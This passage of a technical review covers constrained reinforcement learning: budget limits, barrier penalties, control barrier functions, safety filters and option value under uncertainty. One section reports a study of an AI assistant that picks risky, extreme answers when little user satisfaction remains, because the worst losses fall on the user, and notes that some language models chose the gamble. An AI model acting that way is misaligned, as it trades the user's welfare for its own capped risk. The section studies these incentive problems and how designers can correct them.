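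With a single limit, a planner can approximate the best reward without overspending. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reverses the problem by finding the least the agent can spend while still earning a given reward. The state includes the reward the agent still has to earn, and rounding this figure can reduce the reward slightly but can't cause overspending. The method finds near-optimal deterministic policies under one average, every-path or anytime limit, which had been an open problem for nearly 25 years. It can't handle chance constraints or several limits, for which no efficient method can guarantee a policy that is both feasible and near-optimal unless P = NP.

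McMahan's 2025 method handles these cases by allowing small violations of the limits. It covers average, chance and every-path limits, their anytime versions, and combinations of them. Its assumptions about costs are similar to McMahan and Zhu's, and the number of limits must again be fixed.

| Problem | Difficulty | What an efficient method can find |
|---|---|---|
| Average limits, randomised policies | Easy | An optimal policy |
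| One average, every-path or anytime limit, deterministic policies | Exact solution is NP-hard | A near-optimal policy within the limit |
| Chance constraints, or several limits with deterministic policies | Finding any feasible policy can be NP-hard | The best reward, with each limit exceeded by at most ε |
| Limit on expected future cost after every history | Policies that depend only on the current state are NP-hard even to approximate | A near-optimal policy that uses the history, with small violations |

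The bottom row is surprising because far more policies use the history than don't. Gan and Mandal avoid writing out such a policy in full. For each state, they approximate the set of reward and cost pairs that feasible policies can achieve from that state. The agent keeps one of these pairs as its target, much as the robot keeps track of its remaining budget, and uses it to choose an action and a new target for each possible next state.

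### When running out ends the process

An anytime limit forbids any action that might exhaust the budget. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that may take such actions but have to stop if they run out. Rewards are added to the budget and losses come out of it. An agent with budget b that receives reward R gains

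max(R, −b)

because it can't lose more than it has. The value of a budget is the expected value of this quantity plus the expected value of continuing, if anything is left. With a small budget, the first part favours gambling, because the worst losses fall on someone else. The second part favours caution, because an agent that has stopped earns nothing more.

Their example is an AI assistant whose user leaves when her satisfaction reaches zero:

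| Action | Effect on satisfaction | Expected effect | Expected gain with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and 10 points, the assistant chooses the extreme answer because the possible loss of 100 counts as only 10, although the moderate answer is better for the user on average. The assistant chooses the extreme answer when satisfaction is below 50 and the moderate one when it is above 50.

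A larger budget can reduce the expected gain in the last round, from 9 with a budget of 10 points to 7 with a budget of 50 or more, because the assistant has more to lose. Unspent charge in the errand example had the opposite effect because the robot could use it later with no risk of losing it to bad luck.

With many rounds left, the assistant becomes cautious. It can get from 10 points to 21 by asking for detail eleven times, after which one bad moderate answer no longer ends the conversation. Two extreme answers would take it to 30 sooner, but with a 10% chance that the user leaves, which matters more when the rest of the conversation is worth more. In the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stopped taking the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

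They prove three general results, which describe choices and don't assume that the agent likes or dislikes risk:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and a long future, it chooses the action most likely to let it continue, provided that this action is sufficiently safer than the others.
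- With a small budget near the end, it chooses by the possible gains and ignores how large the losses are.

The reward for each outcome is the same throughout. Only the remaining budget and the number of rounds change. The results assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that optimises perfectly.

If the user or employer bears the losses that the agent escapes, the agent's incentives differ from theirs. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help, because an assistant with 10 points left loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can instead reward the outcomes of a safe action, if that action never leads to the outcomes of the dangerous one. In the last round, with 10 points left, adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral result would make the assistant ask for detail. McMahan and Zhu similarly criticize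 methods that end an episode when the agent overspends but let it keep what it has earned, because these methods give the agent a reason to break the limit.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a small version of the problem. A player starts with $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game stops if the player runs out of money. If the player never has to pay losses beyond the money they have, starting with gold in a three-round game gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better.

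Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for the three-round game when told to think as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. All the models chose silver for the ten-round game.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical test. The choice of silver with three rounds is hard to interpret because the prompt included the instruction to "pay up" after a loss but not the rule that unpaid debt is forgiven. Silver would have been the right choice for a model on the assumption that it would owe the remaining $9.

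## Methods for keeping a margin from the boundary, and what the margin costs

An agent can keep a margin from the budget boundary or the state boundary. Either margin usually reduces the agent's reward, so a designer needs a reason to include one and a way to choose its size.

### Logarithmic barriers

A logarithmic barrier is a penalty that grows without limit as slack runs out. It comes from interior-point methods in optimisation, and Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought it to constrained reinforcement learning. With one budget, their agent in effect maximises

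J_r(π) + (1/t) · log( δ − J_C(π) )

where t is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as slack goes to zero, so the agent never gains by using the last of its budget. Extra cost lowers the barrier term at a rate of 1/(t × slack). At t = 1, this works like a price of 1 per unit when 1 unit is left and 10 per unit when 0.1 is left.

The agent stops spending where this price equals the shadow price λ*. Its slack is then 1/(tλ*), and the reward it gives up is λ* times that, or 1/t. For the workshop's machine, with a budget of 7 and a shadow price of 0.83, the results are:

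| t | Unused budget | Reward (best possible: 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 7.45 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 7.48 |

Liu and colleagues prove that with m budgets the loss is at most m/t. Their proof assumes that any policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall. This is true when the policy is represented by its occupancy measure, but not in general when it is represented by a neural network.

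*CSPO* (2026) points out that a large t makes the gradients steeper near the limit. The barrier's penalty on each additional unit of cost doubles whenever the slack halves. At t = 1, the machine's cost has to rise by 0.6 units to halve the slack, but at t = 50 a rise of 0.012 is enough. An agent that estimates its cost from sample runs can rarely control it that precisely.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, calculate how much data such steering needs. Their agent starts from a policy known to be safe and takes smaller steps when it estimates that little slack is left. They prove that, under certain conditions, every policy it tries during training stays within the budget with high probability and keeps slack at least proportional to 1/t. The number of runs needed to estimate the gradient to a given accuracy can grow with the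 inverse fourth power of the slack, so an agent with half the slack can need 16 times as many runs.

Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to come within ε of the best reward. A comparable method that only keeps violations at zero on average over training needs 1/ε⁴, and they attribute the difference to safe exploration. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a million times as many samples with their method and ten thousand times as many with the other.

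The barrier can keep an agent well below its limit even when the limit is loose. In a simulated task called Point-Gather, an agent collects apples and should avoid bombs. Liu and colleagues loosened the limit to an average of one bomb per episode. Their agent and one trained by constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method, then earned almost as much as agents with no limit. The CPO agent picked up about 1 bomb per episode, more than the 0.8 of an untrained policy, while the barrier agent picked up about 0.25. The extra bombs brought the CPO agent almost no extra reward, so in this task the margin reduced reward very little.

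### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, gives each state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. It limits how fast an agent may approach the edge of the safe set. In the form used by Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, every action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(current state)

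where κ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With κ = 0.1, the agent may use up at most a tenth of its remaining h in each step, so h can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricted motion only at the edge itself. The modern condition applies throughout the safe set.

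A safety filter adds this condition to an existing controller. At each step the controller proposes an action, and if that action isn't permitted, the filter replaces it with the closest one that is.

Consider again the delivery robot rolling towards the stairs, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 metre per second squared. Distance alone won't do as h, because braking changes the speed directly and the distance only through the speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a filter of this kind can't enforce a condition on which the control has no direct effect. A function that works is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

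h = d − v²/2

where d is the distance to the top step in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. If a is the robot's acceleration (negative when it brakes), h falls in each step by (1 + a) times the distance travelled. Full braking leaves h unchanged, while coasting uses it up metre for metre.

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the stairs and moving at 2 metres per second, so h = 1. The filter runs every 0.1 seconds with κ = 0.1, and the controller proposes to keep the same speed. That would reduce h to 0.8, but the condition requires at least 0.9. The filter therefore applies the gentlest braking that satisfies the condition, about 0.49 metres per second squared. If the controller had proposed braking at 0.6, the filter would have left the command unchanged.

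The constant κ sets how early the filter overrides the controller, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains for an equivalent parameter. Suppose the robot approaches from 4 metres away at 2 metres per second:

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts braking at | 2 metres | 4 metres |
| Hardest braking | 1 m/s² | 0.76 m/s² |
| Time to come within half a metre of the stairs | 2.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

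In exchange for those 0.3 seconds, the robot can cope with worn brakes. If the brakes can deliver only 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop. With κ = 1 it has only 2 metres, so it goes over the edge at about 0.9 metres per second. It stays on the floor with κ = 0.1, because it never needs to brake harder than the worn brakes allow. A designer who also wants to keep a fixed distance from the edge can subtract that distance from h. With h = d − v²/2 − 0.5, the robot always stops at least half a metre short of the edge.

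The guarantee depends on a valid h, which is often hard to construct. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases where no action satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the motors or brakes. If the designer had assumed the robot's brakes were twice as strong and written h as d − v²/4, then at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per second the filter would require braking of 2 metres per second squared, which the robot can't supply.

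A filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that filters can create resting points that the original controller didn't have. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind a pillar may stop permanently in front of the pillar, because braking always changes the controller's command less than turning does.

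A safety filter that makes the smallest possible correction at each step does not always minimise the total correction. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how much correction a vehicle would still need from each state, and let the filter act early when this would avoid larger corrections later. In simulated quadrotor flights around two obstacles from 100 starting points, this cut the total correction by about half on average. The barrier condition remained a strict requirement, so errors in the network could cause unnecessary corrections but not collisions. *CBF-RL* (2025) keeps the filter on during training and penalises the agent whenever the filter has to act, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

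### A penalty that starts below the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply a margin to the budget. They motivate their method, IP3O, with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, where a slip would be costly, but too large a bonus for staying dry could keep the robot from ever reaching the rock. They therefore reward slack with a bonus that levels off. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

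x, if x ≥ 0

w · ( exp(x/w) − 1 ), if x < 0

The constant w sets how far below the limit the bonus reaches. At or above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds η to the penalty. At w below the limit, it adds 37% of η, and at 5w below, less than 1%. The penalty is finite above the limit, so training can start from a policy that exceeds the limit, which a logarithmic penalty doesn't allow.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that this penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged if η is at least the shadow price. The workshop's machine is a counterexample. With a budget of 7 and the values η = 20 and w = 0.5 from their experiments, the machine stops spending where 20 · exp(−slack/0.5) equals the shadow price of 0.83. It leaves 1.6 units unused and earns 6.2 instead of 7.5. The proof fails just below the limit, where a large η makes the agent value slack more than the reward it could earn by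 using it. They concede in their supplement that the bonus still acts below the limit and restricts the reward.

In the experiments, IP3O competed with eight other methods for constrained problems and with ordinary PPO, which ignores the constraint. The cost limit was 25 in all three main benchmarks, but Hazra and colleagues chose a different w for each:

| Benchmark | Task | w | Result for IP3O |
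|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Safety Velocity | Four simulated robots run under a speed limit | 0.5 | Within the limit; two methods earned more on two of the robots but broke it |
| Safety Gymnasium | Robots reach goals or buttons and avoid hazards | 0.1 | Frequent violations, but much higher reward, especially on the goal tasks |
| Bullet Safety Gymnasium | Balls and cars circle or reach a goal within boundaries | 1.0 | Best compliance overall, with slightly lower reward |

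The paper shows these results only as learning curves, so it gives no exact figure for the loss of reward. The clearest evidence about the margin comes from two of the running robots, on which Hazra and colleagues varied w. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, and raising it above 0.5 improved compliance little. IPO's logarithmic penalty acts whenever there is slack, so the paper is wrong to include IPO among the earlier penalty methods that it says act only after a violation.

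### Rewarding room to manoeuvre

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, keep a vehicle away from obstacles by rewarding the space it can still reach. They start from empowerment, the information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state. In a continuous world without noise, this quantity is infinite, because even the tiniest difference between two actions shows up in the result. They replace it with the logarithm of the volume that the vehicle can reach in a fixed time without a collision, and multiply the navigation reward by it:

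r(x) = exp( −distance to target ) · log( c · volume )

To estimate the volume, a simulator runs 150 one-second trajectories from the vehicle's current state and compares the end points of the trajectories that crash with those of the trajectories that don't. The volume depends on speed as well as position, so it is smaller for a drone flying fast towards a wall than for one hovering in the same place. The reward is positive only if the volume exceeds 1/c, so a smaller c requires a larger volume.

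Because the two factors are multiplied, the vehicle can't earn much by hovering in open space far from its target, where the navigation reward is close to zero. The formula has a weakness when the target is in a tight space. If the volume there is below 1/c, the logarithm is negative, so the vehicle loses more reward per step as it approaches the target.

In a maze with a short, narrow path and a long, wide one, an agent trained by PPO on the navigation reward alone took the narrow path and had more collisions, while the C-STEP agent took the wide one. Daubt and Redder also flew a simulated drone past an obstacle on 100 maps:

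| Agent | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation reward only | 82% | 6.56 seconds |
| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 seconds |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 seconds |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 seconds |

The agent with c = 0.5 took 16% longer than the baseline and spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. But the baseline's only penalty for a collision was the end of the episode, and a simple added penalty might have closed part of the gap. Daubt and Redder call the study preliminary and leave comparisons with other safety methods, significance tests and trials on real hardware for later.

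### Treating unused budget as a defect

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, takes the opposite view of slack. Since an optimal policy uses its whole budget when the constraint is active, Fan and colleagues designed an update that pulls the policy towards the limit from either side. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each one fastest. The tangential component of the update is the part of g_r that remains after removing whatever lies along g_c:

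g_r − ( ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² ) · g_c

A small step in this direction raises the reward and leaves the cost practically unchanged. The normal component, up to a constant factor, is

−( J_C − δ ) · g_c / ‖g_c‖

The normal component of the update lowers the cost of a policy that is over budget and raises the cost of one that is under budget, in proportion to the gap. The tangential component is the part of the reward gradient g_r that is perpendicular to the cost gradient g_c. If g_r = (3, 4) and g_c = (0, 2), the tangential component is (3, 0). For a policy 5 units under budget, the normal component is (0, 5) times the constant of proportionality.

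They prove that, with exact gradients and a cost gradient that never vanishes, the policy's cost converges to the budget. This is a drawback if using the last part of the budget doesn't increase the reward. With a budget of 12, for example, the workshop's machine does best by running fast all the time, which earns 10 and leaves 2 units unused. To use those 2 units, it would have to run a fifth of the time on the wasteful setting, which makes nothing, and its earnings would fall to 8. The CPO agent in Point-Gather behaved similarly when it picked up more bombs than an untrained policy.

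Fan and colleagues tested their method on one Safety Gymnasium task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. They compared it with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and reducing cost, and ESPO, which balances the two gradients. Their boundary-seeking agent earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. The paper shows these results only as curves, and Fan and colleagues caution that one task doesn't establish a general ranking. They measure success mainly by the absolute gap between cost and limit, so a policy 3 units over the limit scores the same as one 3 units under it.

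### What would justify a margin

Estimation error is the simplest reason to leave budget unused. If an agent estimates its cost from samples, a policy that appears exactly on budget will be over it about half the time. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20. After 100 episodes, the standard error is 2, so the agent needs an estimate of about 21.7 or lower to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. After 400 episodes, an estimate of 23.4 is low enough. This margin should therefore shrink as the agent collects more data.

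Ni and Kamgarpour's proof and grid-world test bear most directly on this. Their agent stayed within its limits throughout training and set its own step sizes from samples, while IPO and another method needed hand-tuned step sizes to stay within the limits. The convergence proof for the boundary-seeking method assumes that the agent has the exact value of its cost, so it doesn't cover the version that Fan and colleagues ran, which uses a rough estimate.

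Noise at deployment justifies a margin on an average budget only if the noise was absent in training, since otherwise the expected cost already includes it. Liu and colleagues found that an agent could still meet its limit with random noise added to its actions at a level of 0.5, but the agent had trained with that noise. Hazra and colleagues motivate IP3O with an uncertain environment but report no test with noise added after training. Massiani and colleagues did add noise after training in their pendulum and hopper experiments, where a higher temperature usually reduced failures. Those experiments tested a margin in states, however, so they give little evidence about how much of a cost budget to leave unused.

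The worn brakes are an example of a system that differs from its model. Ames and colleagues note that if modelling errors push a system out of its safe set, a controller that satisfies the barrier condition will steer it back. This helps a car that drifts out of its lane, but not a robot that has fallen down the stairs. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose dynamics differ from the model. The experiments above don't test this case. Autenrieb and colleagues gave all their filters the same model, and Daubt and Redder predicted the drone's motion from the file that defines the drone in the simulator.

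A cost limit may also be a proxy for a harm that begins well below the limit. If every bomb in Point-Gather does damage, an agent that averages 0.25 bombs per episode is clearly better than one that averages 1 at nearly the same reward. If the limit is instead an allowance, like prepaid electricity, the two agents are about equally good.

A designer who knows the harm per unit of resource use can subtract it from the reward instead of using a barrier. Suppose each unit of electricity a machine uses does harm worth 1. Running slowly earns 1.25 per unit and is still worthwhile, but switching to running fast earns only 0.83 for each extra unit. With a budget of 7, the machine should therefore run slowly and leave 3 units unused. More data about the machine's electricity use would not shrink this margin, because the margin depends on the harm.

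The published results can't show which of these methods gives the most reward for a given margin. IP3O and the boundary-seeking method were both tested on the PointGoal1 task, but no baseline appears in both papers, and IP3O used its smallest w on that benchmark. The C-STEP and quadrotor experiments involve obstacles and have no cost budget. The measures of success conflict too. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 15 complies fully by Hazra and colleagues' standard but does worse than a policy with a cost of 30 on Fan and colleagues' main measure. A fair comparison would train every method on the same task with the same limit, then change the noise or the dynamics and record both reward and violations.

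## When uncertainty favours the flexible choice and when it does not

In the valley example, uncertainty favoured waiting only because news would arrive in time to use it. The planner who expected to learn nothing was just as uncertain as the planner who expected to learn θ, but only the second one waited. This suggests that, contrary to common advice, greater uncertainty does not always call for more flexibility. In other problems, even the prospect of news can favour the less flexible choice.

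### Flexibility as the cost of moving

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, define flexibility by which positions an agent can still reach and at what cost. Let G(a, k) be the set of later positions the agent can reach from position a at a cost of at most k. Position a is more flexible than position b if G(a, k) contains G(b, k) for every k.

Suppose a firm is choosing between two office leases. Moving out after a year costs 2 under the first lease and 10 under the second, so the first is more flexible. Before the fee, moving will be worth either 8 more or 8 less than staying, with equal probability. If the firm has to decide before it knows which, it stays under either lease, so the lower fee is worth nothing. If it finds out first, it still never moves under the second lease, but under the first it moves half the time and gains 6 each time, for an average of 3. The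 firm should therefore pay up to 3 more for the first lease if it expects to find out before it has to decide, and no more than for the second lease otherwise.

Jones and Ostroy relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects to receive, and use the idea to explain why people hold money and other liquid assets. The lease example also shows the effect of greater uncertainty by itself. If the stakes double from 8 to 16, the value of the cheap exit rises from 3 to 4 for a firm that learns, but stays at zero for a firm that learns nothing. Raising the stakes further adds nothing, because the firm that learns then moves out after bad news under either lease, and the first lease only saves it 8 in fees half the time.

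But better information doesn't always make extra alternatives more valuable. The diner in the earlier example is equally likely to be hungry or not. If she learns her appetite before ordering, a menu of steak and salad is worth 9, and adding an omelette leaves it at 9. If she has to order in advance, adding the omelette raises the menu's value from 5.5 to 6, because it is a safe choice whether or not she turns out to be hungry.

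Better information tends to favour flexible choices, which economists call the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. The lease example meets this condition, but the menu example does not, because learning the diner's appetite is worth 3.5 with the short menu and only 3 with the long one.

### Epstein's condition

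Many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much land to pave. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a condition for these. The agent chooses x₁, sees a signal about an uncertain quantity Z, and then chooses x₂. If the signal leaves the agent with beliefs b, the best expected utility is

J(x₁, b) = max over x₂ of E[ U(x₁, x₂, Z) ]

The condition concerns the marginal value of x₁, the rate at which J rises with x₁. If this marginal value is a convex function of beliefs, a more informative signal raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If the marginal value is concave, a more informative signal lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If the marginal value is neither convex nor concave, better information can move the best x₁ in either direction, depending on the signals.

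A more informative signal spreads the agent's possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. This raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

Epstein's first application concerns a planner who can turn farmland into highway but can't turn it back. Suppose an acre is equally likely to be worth 30 more or 20 less next year as farmland than as highway. If the planner won't learn which before deciding next year, they keep the acre as farmland, for an average advantage of 5. If they will learn, they keep it as farmland only in the first case, and the average advantage rises to 15. An unpaved acre is therefore worth more when the planner expects to learn, so they pave less this year.

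A firm that can order machines now at a low price or later at a higher one should likewise order fewer now if it will learn more before the later order. If the firm turns out to want more machines, an extra machine ordered early saves it from paying the later price. If it turns out to have too many, the extra machine is worth only what it adds to profit. The marginal value of an early machine is the smaller of these two amounts, and this minimum is concave in the firm's beliefs.

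A person who expects to learn something useful soon may save more or less, even though saving leaves her free to decide later how to use the money. Epstein shows that better information raises her savings if her relative risk aversion is below 1 and lowers them if it is above 1. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly she dislikes gambles over a fixed share of her wealth.

Suppose she has 100 to spend over three periods and doesn't discount the future. Savings earn nothing between the first two periods, and between the second and third they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. She may or may not learn which before she decides how much to spend in the second period. For the utility functions that Epstein uses, her savings in the first period are:

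| Relative risk aversion | Savings if she learns nothing in time | Savings if she learns the return in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes her better off in later periods, so she can afford to spend more now. The second effect is stronger when she is unwilling to let her spending vary much from period to period, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the irreversibility effect fails in this case.

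This example also shows that the two things people may mean by "more uncertainty" can have opposite effects. If she learns nothing early and her relative risk aversion is above 1, a riskier return makes her save more. Earlier news about the return makes her save less. But in Epstein's model of a firm that orders capital before it hires labour, a riskier price and earlier news about it change the capital order in the same direction, if the news is perfect. Knowing how uncertain someone is therefore doesn't tell us how flexible she should be.

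Epstein's condition can be hard to check because it concerns J, which one must find by solving the later problem. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, give a necessary and sufficient condition on the model's own ingredients. They find that the answer is generically ambiguous and identify all the kinds of model in which it isn't. They note that these include all the classical models, so the textbook cases may make the irreversibility effect look more general than it is.

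### When acting is the only way to learn

In all these examples, the information arrives whatever the agent does first. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may not know whether the rock off the California coast holds enough oil to be worth extracting until it drills exploratory wells. If the company can learn only by developing, Fisher and Hanemann write, this "strengthens the case for some development".

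In the valley example with an immediate gain of 10, developing now was worth 20, waiting and learning θ was worth 30, and waiting without learning was worth 10. If the planner can learn θ only by building, waiting is worth 10 instead of 30, so developing now is better.

The planner may also be able to build on part of the valley first. Suppose that building on a share c reveals θ for certain. That share is worth 20c, and developing the rest only after good news is worth 30(1 − c), for a total of 30 − 10c. A pilot project on a tenth of the valley is therefore worth 29, almost as much as learning θ without building. If building on a share c instead reveals θ only with probability c, the total is 10 + 30c − 20c², and the best plan is to develop three-quarters of the valley immediately, which is worth 21.25.

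Fisher and Hanemann argue that the best amount of development depends on how development produces information. If any amount is enough to reveal the information, the planner should start small. If each further acre adds less information than the last, an intermediate amount may be best. They also argue that learning depends on development less often than it seems in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without flooding the valley.

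### When information improves as actions expire

Waiting can also remove some of the agent's alternatives. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study what they call maturing Markov decision processes. These have scheduled stages, and at each new stage the agent knows more but at least one action has permanently expired. For example, a shop may have a cheap supplier that takes orders only on Monday and a more expensive one that takes them until Thursday, when a better forecast is available.

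At each stage, some actions are about to expire and others will persist into the next stage. Ending the stage also counts as an expiring action. For the persistent actions, Liu and colleagues compare three values:

- J_now is the value of taking the best one now.
- J_delay is the value of choosing one now and carrying it out in the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of waiting for the new information and then choosing.

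The information gain is δ = J_adapt − J_delay, which is never negative. The delay cost c is an upper bound on what the agent loses by postponing any persistent action. The theorem states that if c ≤ δ, the agent can find an optimal decision by looking only at the expiring actions. This is because waiting is worth at least J_adapt = J_delay + δ, while taking a persistent action now is worth at most J_delay + c.

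In the valley, developing and permanently rejecting the project are both persistent actions. The information gain is the planner's quasi-option value of 20, and the delay cost is the immediate gain of 10, so the planner can safely wait. If the immediate gain is 25, the delay cost exceeds the information gain and the theorem no longer determines the best action. Developing at once is best in this case, but an expiring action might still be best in other problems where the delay cost exceeds the information gain.

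A second theorem covers the case c > δ, where the agent has to consider the expiring actions and any persistent action worth more than the best of them. This is true almost by definition, so it is useful only if a designer can identify those persistent actions without solving the whole problem. Liu and colleagues do this with bounds, discarding a persistent action if even an optimistic estimate of its value is no higher than the value of some workable plan that starts with an expiring action.

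#### The ordering experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the first theorem on a simulated shop that orders stock for 13 weeks. The regular supplier charges 1 per unit and stops taking orders on Monday. The flexible supplier charges 1.5 and takes orders until Thursday. Both deliver the following Monday. Next week's demand is low, medium or high, and the forecast of its level is right 58% of the time on Monday and 80% on Thursday. Postponing an order from the flexible supplier costs nothing, so c = 0 and the theorem applies.

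They trained agents with PPO, the standard learning method used earlier as a baseline. One group could order from either supplier on Monday, and the other had to wait until Thursday to place flexible orders. Over ten pairs of training runs, the restricted agents earned 2,514.0 on average and the unrestricted ones 2,381.5. The paired gain was 132.5, with a 95% interval from 56.6 to 213.0.

The restriction produced this gain by removing choices that the agent would otherwise have had to learn to avoid. The gain is not an option value, because an unrestricted agent can also wait until Thursday, and the best possible policy therefore earns the same in both groups. A test on a simulated cash-management problem with five accounts supports this reading. The restriction helped agents trained by PPO, but a planner that solved an optimisation problem at each step chose exactly the same transfers with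 and without it. In a larger version with ten accounts, the restriction also helped the planner slightly.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that better information makes the restriction more useful. The Thursday forecast raised earnings by 354.5 for the restricted agents and by 286.1 for the others, a difference of 68.4 (95% interval 3.0 to 136.2). This forecast was right 80% of the time, a setting Liu and colleagues chose after trying several on the same test cases. At 75% and at 85%, the interval included zero.

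#### When waiting costs money

In another version, Liu and colleagues added a surcharge to each flexible order placed on Thursday and reduced the regular supplier's capacity. They calculated the best decision exactly for 12 starting situations in the final ordering week. Up to a surcharge of about 0.54 per unit, a little over a third of the flexible supplier's ordinary price, the shop loses nothing by leaving all flexible orders until Thursday. Above that, it should place some of them on Monday if its shelves are empty and the forecast for the delivery week is medium or high.

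| Surcharge | Situations (of 12) that require an early flexible order | Average loss from always waiting, final week | Trained agents over all 13 weeks: always waiting minus free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +43.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +179.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.6 | +209.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.8 | +52.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 22.6 | −91.2 |

At a surcharge of 1 or 2, an agent that can calculate the best decision should not always wait, but agents that had to learn from a limited number of trials still did better by always waiting. A rule about when to commit can therefore help a learner even where it is slightly wrong. At a surcharge of 3, the rule was wrong often enough that the learners did worse with it too.

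When Liu and colleagues used their bounds to decide which early flexible orders to allow, they lost no optimal value in any of the situations they checked. In the final-week problem with a surcharge of 1, agents trained with this rule earned 1.3 more than agents that always waited. They earned 22.3 more with a surcharge of 3, and 1.9 less with no surcharge.

### Information that arrives too late

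Planning to react to new observations does not help an agent that sees the danger only after the damage is done. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues prove a result of this kind in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026) and test it on simulated robots. They give two examples that look similar but call for different plans.

In the first, an agent can cross a patch of ice and reach its goal in 10 steps, or take a detour of 20. Halfway across, it falls through with probability one half and is stuck for the rest of the episode, which counts as 50 steps. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. Planning what to do after a fall does not help, because nothing the agent does then changes the outcome.

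In the second, two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, but one of them is locked. Guessing wrong adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 on average. The agent can instead spend 2 steps looking at a switch that shows which door is open, and reach the goal in 12. Looking helps only because the agent can choose its door afterwards. If a planner has to fix all its actions in advance, looking just adds 2 steps.

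Chowdhury and colleagues consider a planner that can choose between two continuations after seeing what has happened so far. They prove that this choice adds nothing if the same continuation is best whatever the agent sees. One such case is when the agent ends up in the same state in every future where it hasn't failed irreversibly. The same continuation is then best in all of those futures, and the choice makes no difference in the futures where it has failed.

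Suppose the agent in the first example could spend 2 steps testing the ice from the bank to learn whether it would hold. Including the test, it would cross in 12 steps half the time and take the detour in 22 the other half, for an average of 17. That is better than the 20 steps of going straight to the detour, even though the ice is no safer.

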